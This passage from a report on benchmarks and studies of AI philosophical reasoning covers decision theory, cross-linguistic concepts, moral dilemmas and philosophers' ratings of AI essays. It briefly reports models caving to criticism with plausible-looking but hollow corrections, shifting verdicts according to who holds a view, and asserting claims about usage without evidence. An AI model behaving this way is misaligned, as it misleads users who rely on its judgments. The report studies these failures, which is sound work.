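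*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index. A test of whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent and a test of decision theory make up 20 percent each. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that the best models will begin to approach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

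The researchers made the index with Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, and two of the six authors work there. This is a reason to want outside tests. It isn't strong evidence of favouritism, since one of those two also co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 came first.

### Newcomb-like problems

In an earlier project, Oesterheld, Cooper and others got an answer key by choosing philosophical questions that have correct answers. Their 2024 dataset covers problems like Newcomb's, in which a predictor that is right, say, 90 percent of the time has predicted whether you will take only a closed box or also an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

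Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. You can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 if you take only the closed box and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 if you take both, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can cause. The $1,000,000 is already in the closed box or not, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

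Questions about what each decision theory recommends have correct answers, but which theory to follow is a conceptual question on which philosophers still disagree. DTBench, the follow-up to the 2024 dataset, separates the two kinds of question. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

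Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the 407 questions correctly, compared with the 40 percent expected from random guessing. But the best models remain well below LMCA's estimated ceiling. This contrast fits Weinberg's expectation that AI systems will be good at working out what follows from what. A model may therefore tell someone correctly what both theories recommend and then misjudge an argument for preferring one of them.

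The 130 attitude questions don't measure competence, and training on another subject can change a model's answers to them. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. Afterwards, all four agreed with evidential decision theory somewhat less often, and three agreed with causal decision theory more often. The two subjects may be sensibly connected, because someone who treats their choice as evidence about what many copies of them will do can become less cautious about risk. Even so, a user who asked one of these models about Newcomb's problem before and after the training might have received different advice, although nobody had found a new argument.

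## Errors with subtle and culture-specific concepts

The tests of counterexamples and arguments were almost entirely in English, and so is most of the text that language models learn from. About 90 percent of the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was in English and about 0.1 percent in Japanese. A model trained on such text may write good Japanese and still classify cases as an English speaker would.

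### When one word becomes two

French speakers use *savoir* for knowing a fact and *connaître* for knowing a person, while English speakers use "know" for both. Fassio and Gao give many such examples in *Cross-Linguistic Studies in Epistemology*. Mandarin has at least three verbs for "know", one of which, *liǎojiě*, can mean knowing someone well enough to predict how they will behave.

A model can manage splits like these if they only separate senses that English speakers already distinguish. The task is harder when a language has no ordinary word for part of a definition. Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but Fassio and Gao report that most languages have no word for "justified", and that Chinese textbooks translate it with an invented term. The usual Japanese verb for "believe" suits deep convictions and sounds strange when applied to ordinary beliefs.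 A literal Japanese translation of the definition could therefore seem to say that people know it is raining only if they are deeply convinced of it. Iida adds in *Knowledge and Belief Through the Mirror of Japanese* that Japanese scholars coined the nouns for "knowledge" and "belief", or borrowed them from traditional texts, to express foreign concepts.

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard include knowing among 65 basic concepts that they say every language can express. In *Manifesto*, Stich and Mizumoto (2018) reply that, for the purposes of philosophy, two words express the same concept only if their speakers would give the same verdicts on cases like Gettier's. They say Wierzbicka and Goddard have not collected evidence of this kind. By this demanding standard, even two English speakers who disagree about Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins may have different concepts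 of knowledge. But the standard is sensible for an adviser, because someone who asks whether Smith knows something wants a verdict on a case.

### *Shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*

Japanese has two common translations of "know". Roughly, people use *shitte-iru* for having a piece of information and *wakatte-iru* for having grasped it. A smoker who says he knows he should stop, but can't, would normally use *wakatte-iru*.

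The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto has studied the Japanese verbs *wakatte-iru* and *shitte-iru* for years. He argues that they express different concepts of knowledge and that only *wakatte-iru* is sensitive to practical abilities, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *Epistemology for the Rest of the World*, which he co-edited. He was surprised to find that *wakatte-iru* is closer to "know" than *shitte-iru* is, according to the *2016 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research. In *Is KNOW a semantic universal*, Farese (2017) instead concludes that *shitte-iru* matches "know" exactly and *wakatte-iru* has a more complex meaning.

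Mizumoto compared people's verdicts on cases, while Farese examined how the verbs are used in Japanese texts and tried to paraphrase each in simpler terms. Both could be right about what they studied, but a person or language model translating Gettier's paper into Japanese still has to choose a verb.

The choice matters less than one might expect when the question is whether someone knows how to do something. Mizumoto, in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, describes two cases. Tom has never skied, but he has read a beginner's book from cover to cover and watched many skiing videos. Ken sings badly until a surgeon operates on him in his sleep, without his knowledge, and he finds to his surprise that he can sing perfectly. In an earlier study, these percentages of people said that Tom knows how to ski and that Ken knows how to sing well:

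| | English "know" | *Shitte-iru* | *Wakatte-iru* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, who has only read about skiing | 18 | 58 | 57 |
| Ken, who can sing after surgery | 70 | 22 | 14 |

The results for the two Japanese verbs were similar, and both were very different from the English results. Mizumoto then repeated the study with *shitte-iru*, giving about 100 people in each group a single case so that other cases couldn't influence their answers. The gaps between English and Japanese speakers grew. In Tom's case, 19 percent of English speakers and 68 percent of Japanese speakers said he knew how to ski, and in Ken's case the figures were 79 and 17 percent.

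A difference in meaning between the Japanese and English sentences explains these results more plausibly than people's tendency to read more into a sentence than it literally means. That tendency could explain one of the results, but to explain both it would have to make Japanese speakers more willing than English speakers to say that Tom knows and less willing to say that Ken does. Mizumoto and his colleagues suggest that the Japanese phrase is about knowing how one ought to ski. Tom has learned that from his book, whereas Ken has no idea what he is doing differently.

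This explanation depends on the whole phrase, so the results don't show that *shitte-iru* by itself means something different from "know". In another survey, 63 percent of English speakers found it unnatural to say "I know how to swim, though I can't swim" after reading a book about swimming, but at most 16 percent of Japanese speakers objected to the Japanese versions. Someone who knows which letters to write can normally write them, and about 80 percent of both groups objected to a sentence about knowing how to spell "silhouette" but being unable to spell it.

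Philosophers have long debated whether knowing how to do something is just a matter of knowing facts. Both sides usually assume that someone who knows how to swim has some ability to swim. If a student asks about this debate in Japanese, a model could give a fluent summary of the English literature and leave the student puzzled about why anyone would assume this. A good answer would explain that the English phrase "know how to" usually implies an ability, while its Japanese counterpart doesn't.

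### *Ren*

Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as goodness. They disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. John McDowell argued that people who didn't understand why a community admires or condemns certain acts might be unable to predict which new acts it would describe with the same word. If so, nobody can learn a thick concept from a list of features. A language model learns from many examples of a word in use, which is better than a list, but for a foreign word many of those examples may be in translation.

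*Ren* is the central virtue in the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius. It has been translated variously as "benevolence", "humaneness" and "goodness". In one passage a student, Zai Wo, suggests that people should mourn their parents for one year instead of three. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes so soon. Zai Wo says he would. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says that he lacks *ren*, pointing out that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms.

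A man who cuts short his mourning might be cold or ungrateful, but English speakers could still call him benevolent if he is kind to the living. A model that treated *ren* as another word for benevolence would therefore probably misjudge Zai Wo. "Goodness" covers his failing but is too broad for other passages, where Confucius says that someone can have courage without *ren* and lists *ren* as one virtue alongside courage and wisdom.

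Scholars also disagree about what *ren* is. Confucius tells one student that it means loving people, and another that it means restraining oneself and returning to ritual. In a 1993 article, the philosopher Kwong-loi Shun discussed two interpretations of the connection with ritual. On one, having *ren* consists in following the traditional rituals. On the other, the rituals are a means of developing and expressing it. Zai Wo could defend himself by arguing that one year of mourning expresses gratitude just as well as three, but only if the rituals are a means. An adviser who simply translates *ren* as "benevolence" hides both this dispute and the case that makes the translation doubtful.

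Published tests of whether models can apply *ren* or the two Japanese verbs to new cases are hard to find, so mistakes like these, though plausible, are mostly undocumented.

### How much people's verdicts vary

To judge whether a model has misjudged a case, researchers need to know what people would say about it, which has been difficult to find out. In 2001 the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published students' verdicts on a case like Gettier's. Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has had a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Among students in the United States with a Western background, 49 of 66 (74 percent) said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car and doesn't really know it. Only 10 of 23 students with an East Asian background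 (43 percent) and 9 of 23 with a South Asian background (39 percent) agreed.

In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich reported a similar difference over names. In their story, the only thing John has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but Gödel stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. They asked students whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the thief or the man who proved the theorem. American students chose the thief in a little over half of their answers, and students in Hong Kong did so in just under a third.

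These studies suggested that philosophers had wrongly assumed that everyone shared their verdicts. But the 2001 samples were small, and later researchers mostly failed to find the difference over Gettier cases. In 2013, Jennifer Nagel and colleagues found no such difference between ethnic groups. Machery and colleagues then compared people in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India, and found that people in all four countries tended to deny knowledge in at least some Gettier cases. So Japanese and English speakers may largely agree about Gettier cases even though they disagree about Tom and Ken.

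The way researchers present a case can also affect the answers. *Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) found that people were less convinced by a Gettier case if they had just read about someone with a justified but false belief. Two Gettier cases with the same structure but different stories also produced markedly different answers.

*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports a similar effect in a study of whether people need more evidence to know something when a mistake would have serious consequences. The study covered 17 populations in 11 countries, who spoke 14 languages. Researchers can say how much evidence somebody has and ask whether they know, for example whether a student who has proofread an essay twice knows that it has no errors, or they can ask how many times the student must proofread it before knowing this. Across cultures, the consequences of a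 mistake affected answers to the second kind of question but not the first. If a model's answers matched people's on only one kind, it would be hard to tell whether the mismatch came from the model or from the way the question was asked.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The largest multilingual test of models' moral verdicts uses about 40 million human responses from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 such dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the options in both orders.

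For each model, the researchers calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then measured its distance from the human proportions:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences)

The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A model that differed from people by 24.5 percentage points on each of the six preferences would score 0.6. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o Mini was furthest from people, mainly because it took the same side nearly every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, which not everyone does.

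Failing to reproduce the spread of human opinion is a questionable reason to mark a model down. Suppose 80 percent of people would spare a child rather than an old man. A model that always spares the child agrees with a randomly chosen person 80 percent of the time. A model that spares the child in a random 80 percent of cases agrees with such a person only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but this second model gets a perfect score because the score measures how well a model reproduces the spread of opinion. A model with a poor score may therefore still give the verdicts that most people accept.

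The models' answers depended on the language. Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were closest to people's overall, always favoured humans over animals in most languages, but gave more weight to animals in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, including Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference for the fit over the unfit. Most models showed no significant connection between misalignment and the number of people who speak a language, which is a rough guide to how much training text is available. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

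This is encouraging, but it has little bearing on concepts like *ren*. A boy and an old man are easy to describe in any language, so the test measures preferences, not understanding of difficult words. It also can't show why the answers changed. A model may have learned something from Georgian speakers about animals, or Google Translate may have produced an odd Georgian sentence. Because the Moral Machine recorded its visitors' countries but not their languages, Jin and colleagues had to estimate which answers belonged to which language. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier.

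### Fine distinctions in English

A model can also miss a distinction in the language it knows best. We can test for this by changing one detail that matters and checking whether the model's verdict changes too. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman tried this with a standard test of whether someone can work out what another person believes. In the original story, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman kept the familiar wording but made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it contained chocolate.

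Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many results of this kind in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They report that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard tests about belief, but that simple changes to the tests can easily make them fail. They also cite studies in which models contradicted their own ethical judgments when a question was slightly reworded or asked in another language. Much of this research used older models, so the newest ones may not make the same mistakes.

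The evidence is more encouraging for the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, even if the harm is the same. In 2024 Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues generated new dilemmas that varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Both people and language models judged the harm less permissible when it was a means. Because the stories were new, the models can't simply have remembered the answers, though they may still have reacted to phrases such as "in order to".

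Famous cases are less informative. An informal experiment posted online, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, gave five models 40 questions from a survey of professional philosophers. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 would all divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. GPT-4o would do both. The first three models gave the usual reasons, such as that pushing the man uses him as a means. But philosophers have discussed these two cases for decades, so the models could have learned both the verdicts and the reasons without being able to apply the distinction to other cases.

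Comparable tests of lying and misleading are hard to find. One could use the example of Ben, who played games at his desk all weekend and misled his boss by truthfully saying that he was at his desk. If he had added "working on the report", he would have said something false and, on the traditional definition, lied. If he had added "believe me" instead, he would still have been only misleading. A model that can distinguish lying from misleading should change its verdict only for the first addition.

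### Four kinds of error

A model may replace a foreign concept with the nearest English one. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues found that when Llama 2 was producing a word in another language, such as Chinese, it often gave the English equivalent a higher probability than the correct word partway through its internal processing. This is harmless when the two words mean the same thing, but it could cause mistakes with *ren* or *wakatte-iru*. The experiment used simple words and didn't test for such mistakes.

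Models can also give a single answer to a question on which informed people disagree. In the PhilPapers experiment, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all said that the mind is physical. In the survey of philosophers, 52 percent accepted or leaned towards that view and 32 percent rejected it or leaned against it. Consulting all four models would therefore not have provided a range of opinions. However, the experimenter asked each model only once, and the prompt asked how it would answer if it had opinions. The models might have described the disagreement if asked about it.

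Another error is to present one population's judgment as everybody's. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT models' answers to psychological tests with those of people around the world. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the models' (a correlation of −0.70). An answer that reflects American views does no harm if it labels them as American, but it misleads people if it attributes them to "most people". Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar error when it appealed to ordinary usage, without evidence, to show that make-believe is a game.

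Finally, a model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Jin and colleagues wrote five versions of each of their dilemmas about who should die and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. In 76 percent of cases, at least four of the five versions produced the same choice. Tossing a coin for each version would do this 37.5 percent of the time, so the models' choices were far from random. But in about a quarter of cases, at least two versions produced a different choice from the rest.

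## How philosophers rate philosophy written by AI

Philosophical work involves more than sorting cases and judging short critiques. Philosophers have also judged whole answers and essays by AI systems, much as they would judge a colleague's or a student's. Their verdicts have changed a good deal since 2023, more than what they say about AI in general.

### Telling Dennett from GPT-3

Daniel Dennett was one of the best-known philosophers of mind of his generation. In a paper first posted in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser describe giving GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT, extra training on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett ten questions, such as whether people have free will and whether a robot could have beliefs, and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer to each question from the five.

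Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 percent of the time on average. This was better than the 20 percent that guessing would give, but below the 80 percent or more that the researchers had expected. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer 39 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score about the same (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 = 0.51). Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

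This test measured how well the model imitated Dennett. The model had learned from his books, so its better answers may have borrowed his ideas as well as his style. An answer could also sound like Dennett but rest on a bad argument, and an excellent answer would have counted as a failure if he would never have given it. Still, even specialists could not reliably tell a few paragraphs by Dennett from those of GPT-3, which is now a very old model.

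### Too neutral and too passive

A model that imitates a philosopher well may still be little help to one. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers from 14 departments in the United States about how they work and whether language models help them. Those who had hardly used a model tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. Some thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a subject, but none thought models could reliably help with more difficult thinking. The philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

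One problem was that the models presented every side of a question and avoided taking a position. When a philosopher pointed out a mistake, the model apologised at length and offered a correction that only looked convincing. Several of the philosophers found it easy to get a model to contradict itself.

They also found the models passive. A philosopher often begins with a vague sense that something is wrong with a view, and talks to colleagues to find out what it is. The models treated each message as a request for a finished answer, and didn't ask what the philosopher thought or say that they were puzzled too. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "selfhood" (memory, beliefs and consistency) and "initiative" (curiosity and a readiness to act without being asked).

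Some of these complaints are out of date. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 gave firm verdicts and was less likely than the human raters to say it was unsure, so blandness is no longer the obvious problem. Many systems can now also keep information from one conversation to the next. But models may still change their answers for bad reasons, since the ones Wang and Koch tested gave the same moral view different weight depending on who was said to hold it. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 interviews with newer models.

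Others were already much more impressed. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) started an argument among its readers that December. A commenter, Rob Hughes, linked to a conversation in which OpenAI's o1 struggled with variations on classic brainteasers. Another replied that ChatGPT had already solved a puzzle about a boat that Hughes had expected it to fail. A third said that developers patch the puzzles that become famous, so a fair test needs new ones. New puzzles would make the test fairer, but they wouldn't have settled the dispute. A doctoral thesis has to sustain a long argument and add something to what philosophers have already written, and a system could do this but fail at brainteasers, or the reverse.

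### Three years of blind ratings

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 people in philosophy from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 four of them were professors and nine were students, including three undergraduates. Each year the researchers interviewed them and then had them rate answers to philosophical questions without knowing who had written each one.

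The raters had a large part in designing the test. Each of them proposed at least two questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers, and the group reviewed the proposals. They also wrote the rubric together. It has six scales from 1 to 5, for accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality. Eleven professors, who were not among the raters, each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The average scores were:

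| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers were ahead on every scale:

| Scale | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Depth | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 |

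The raters were looking for questions that would expose a machine, so their choice of questions should have favoured the professors, if anyone. That makes the result more impressive than lay readers' preference for GPT-4o's moral advice.

Even so, these numbers are weak evidence. They come from a preprint that describes its data analysis as ongoing and gives only averages, with no measure of uncertainty. With so few raters, the lead of 0.2 for originality could easily be due to chance. Some raters also dropped out. The text implies that 12 were left in 2025, but the table of participants lists 14.

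The professors may not have done their best work. Each was given a random question, so a specialist in aesthetics might have had to answer one about logic. They were paid 40 yuan a year, or about six US dollars, which gave them little incentive to spend long on an answer. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than professors write when they choose the topic and care about the result.

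The professors' average also rose by 0.46 points over the three years, although the same 11 people wrote the answers. They may have improved with practice, but the raters may also have become more generous or the questions easier. The gap between the AI's and the professors' scores is therefore a better guide to the models' progress than the AI's score alone. That gap still changed a lot, with the AI going from 0.60 points behind to 0.44 ahead.

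Originality is particularly hard for a student to rate. Someone who has read a few papers on free will may think an idea is new when a specialist has seen it many times. A language model has learned from far more philosophy than any of the raters had read, so it could score well for originality by repeating ideas that were new to them.

### What the same people said in interviews

In 2023 most of the participants were hostile to AI. A professor of aesthetics called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot", and another participant said many colleagues considered using AI for philosophy to be cheating. A year later most of them accepted it as an assistant with limited uses. One used it to sort through different philosophers' definitions of the sublime, but compared them herself.

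By 2025 the participants were using AI more confidently and had sharper objections to it. They granted that it was good at formal logic, and one student thought it spotted fallacies more reliably than some students did. But they denied that it could really think philosophically. A professor of metaphysics argued that philosophy grows out of living in the world, and that an AI system has no world and so no philosophical problems of its own. In questionnaires, the group's attitudes towards AI in philosophy became more positive in 2024 but less positive in 2025, when their blind ratings put AI ahead.

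Meng and colleagues report that the participants all agreed about AI's basic limitations. So at least some of them must have given AI's answers higher marks than a professor's while denying that AI could think originally.

### Shifting standards, or a clearer idea of philosophy

Weinberg (2026) takes the title of *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* from the version of the study published in 2026. The researchers conclude there that the philosophers didn't adjust their beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg describes a cynical reading, on which the philosophers were changing their standards to defend themselves, and the researchers' kinder one, on which three years of using AI made the philosophers think harder about what philosophy is. He suspects there is some truth in both.

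The cynical reading is quite plausible. The participants chose depth and originality as marks of good philosophy. If a student's essays had scored higher than the professors' on both, nobody would have concluded that the student could not think philosophically. But once AI did well by their own standards, the participants put more weight on confusion, suffering and commitment, which no reader can detect by marking an anonymous essay.

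However, the ratings were about the texts, whereas the interviews were about whatever produced them. Suppose a student finds a brilliant unpublished essay in a dead relative's desk and hands it in. The essay deserves a high mark for originality even though the student deserves no credit for it. Similarly, someone can consistently think that an AI system's answer reads as original and that the system did no original thinking, but they would need to explain where the originality came from.

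Some of the participants' objections also concern abilities that a single finished answer can't reveal, so a system could lack them and still write the best answer. One student tried to show that an AI system's argument about free will led to absurd consequences, but the system went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed found instead that models gave in at once. In both cases the objection failed in its purpose, which is to show the other side exactly what has to change.

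Complaints like the student's are the most useful for improving AI systems, because anyone can check them in a conversation with a newer model. It is much harder to say what would count against the claim that philosophy requires a life in the world. People who make this claim should at least apply it to human work as well. A paper on the logic of conditionals is no worse because its author wrote it without inner struggle. The claim also matters less to someone like Maria, who wants to know whether a promise to her dead father still binds her. She needs good reasons, which she can weigh whether or not their source has lost a parent.

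Some people object to AI in philosophy for a reason that doesn't depend on how its work is rated. One of the 49 replies to Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) came from a reader outside the profession who consults AI about medical symptoms but values philosophy as a way of freeing oneself from received opinions. An excellent answer might not help with that, whether it came from a machine or a professor. This objection is close to Hills's point about understanding, and it is more a reason to use AI differently than to think it writes badly.

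Meng and colleagues could have separated the two readings better by asking everyone in 2023 what an AI system would have to write for them to say it was doing philosophy. Anyone who then saw such writing in 2025 and asked for something else would have shifted their standards.

### AI-written papers in journals

Journals judge philosophy to decide what is worth other people's time. In August 2026 a guest post on Daily Nous described a philosophy journal that had deliberately published an article written largely by AI. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) reports that AI-written articles have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI in philosophy, describes the quality of such papers as "dubious".

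A journal's readers see only the submissions its editors accept, so a published article is weak evidence of what a model usually produces. It shows what someone can achieve with AI after much selection and probably some editing. Editors who know that AI wrote most of a paper may also accept it partly because it is an interesting experiment.

Acceptance by editors who don't know that a paper was written by AI is better evidence, but it is getting weaker too. Weinberg also reports that some referees have used AI to write their reports. The Counterexample Game showed that model judges tend to be lenient, so a paper by one model might be accepted partly because another model reviewed it leniently. In that case, its publication shouldn't be counted as the judgment of philosophers.

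Even a fair acceptance doesn't mean that a paper is right. The same journal can publish one article arguing that people have free will and another arguing that they don't. Both may deserve publication if they are clear and say something new, but at least one has a false conclusion. A true conclusion isn't enough for publication either, since no journal would take a paper that merely argued that slavery is wrong. An AI system that published in every leading journal would have shown that it could contribute to philosophical debates, but readers would still have to examine its arguments to decide whether to accept its conclusions, much as they do with a human author.

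The flood of submissions is a problem even if some of the papers are good, because editors and referees must spend time finding them. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which supports academic philosophy, plans a conference in New York in April 2027 on how the profession should respond. Editors of *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review*, *Ethics* and several other journals have agreed to attend. Commenting on Weinberg's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that such a large and varied community could or should coordinate a single response. He would prefer smaller groups to try different policies without undermining one another. That would also let editors compare the results.

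### A contest for AI essays

Easwaran is also judging a contest that may produce better evidence. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore invited essays that are "primarily AI-generated". Their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, lists David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves among the other judges. The best three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and a further $5,000 is for creative methods of producing them. Entries were due by 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January.

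These judges are much more experienced than most of the raters in Meng and colleagues' study, and should be harder to impress with familiar ideas. But they will know that AI wrote most of what they are reading, and without human essays to compare, they can't show which they would prefer. Entrants can also generate hundreds of essays and submit the best, so the winner will show how good AI philosophy can be when a person has worked to get it, rather than what someone gets by asking a chatbot a question. The organisers partly address this by requiring a report on how each essay was made, so that readers can see whether a person supplied the main idea.

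The rules allow autonomous AI agents to enter if a human "custodian" provides a name and an email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) describes an email from an agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian. Clips said it ran on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had spent the four days it had existed asking people to act on its behalf. It told Weinberg it was not asking him to be its custodian or to fix the rule, and offered the situation as a topic for his readers.

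Weinberg wondered whether someone was playing a joke on him. If the story is true, this agent showed considerable initiative, and its maker had given it only a name and "one direction". Its reasoning was less impressive. The first email complained that the rule excluded agents however good their work was. When Weinberg asked why it objected, it replied that it didn't quite object, and that the real problem was that the contest could only reveal what an AI system does "when a human vouches". But the custodian only has to provide contact details and submit the essay, so it is hard to see how having one would change the philosophy. Weinberg found this part of the reply muddy and thought it might simulate the common human habit of looking for a principled objection to something one simply doesn't like.

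## How to test philosophical reasoning and check the test

An essay contest can show how well AI systems write when people select their best work, but a good essay draws on many abilities at once. Researchers should therefore first choose which kind of help they want to test, then design a test for it. They can learn most from a careful test of how well a system produces and judges objections, which is harder to check than its summaries of philosophers' positions but easier than its recommended conclusions.

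### Writing the items

Suppose researchers want to know whether a system can recognise a good counterexample. They might start with a definition on which stealing is taking something that belongs to somebody else without their permission, and write two attempts to refute it:

- Mia takes Omar's umbrella from a stand, thinking that it is her own. She has not stolen it.
- Mia takes her own umbrella from a stand, thinking that it is Omar's. She has not stolen it.

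The first attempt works because Mia's mistake counts as stealing under the definition. The second fails because the umbrella is hers, so the definition gives the right result. The two attempts are worded almost identically, so a system can't tell them apart by style. If it gets credit only for judging both correctly, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half.

Lawyers have long used the example of someone taking an umbrella by mistake to explain theft, so a model may remember the first case from its training data. The second case helps to catch this, since a model that only remembers that such cases are good counterexamples will wrongly accept it. A test that used only famous cases would be much harder to interpret. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and found that each model gave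 much the same kind of justification for all six. They think this shows rigid reasoning, but it may also be because the models learned from the same discussions of these dilemmas. It is safer to write new cases, ask specialists whether they have seen anything similar, and keep most of the cases unpublished.

People, rather than models, should check that each pair works as intended. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that grammar tests using pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, become easier for models when models do the checking. This could be because models reject the pairs that are hard for them, which may be the ones most worth keeping.

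Researchers also have to decide whether to judge arguments by logical validity or everyday acceptability. "It is raining, so it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is logically valid but strange to say. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares arguments whose validity matches their everyday acceptability with arguments where the two differ. Models trained to reason at length did much worse on the second kind, often worse than related models without that training. A philosophical test should include both kinds and make clear to models and raters which standard applies.

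Longer arguments need more editing than the umbrella cases, since hiding the source did not stop Cooper and colleagues' raters from guessing it. An editor could rewrite all the critiques to a similar length and tone, and the original writers could confirm that their arguments had not changed. Researchers could then show a model the critiques without the positions they criticise. If the model still predicted the experts' ratings well, it would probably be relying on style.

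### Raters who disagree

The raters should come from several philosophical schools, because people who share a background can agree for reasons unrelated to the argument. They should also work in several languages, with some cases originally written in each language. A case about knowledge translated into Japanese may already reflect the translator's choice between *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*, both of which can mean "knows".

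Each rater should judge alone before any discussion. Cooper and colleagues let raters revise their scores after discussion but kept the original scores, so that others can see what changed. The grammar datasets also include every individual judgment. One has 1,693 pairs of sentences, each judged by 12 speakers of Quebec French, so researchers can calculate how many of the 12 chose the intended sentence for each pair.

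A majority vote would treat a case that splits raters 11 to 1 the same as one that splits them 7 to 5. In the first case, a system that agrees with the lone dissenter should have to give a very good reason. In the second, it should get credit for saying that people disagree and explaining why. If all the utilitarians are on one side and all their opponents on the other, the case is a poor test of competence but a good test of whether the system can describe the dispute.

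### Rewording and reversing

Some checks don't require anyone to know the right answer. If a system changes its verdict when someone merely rewords a case, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

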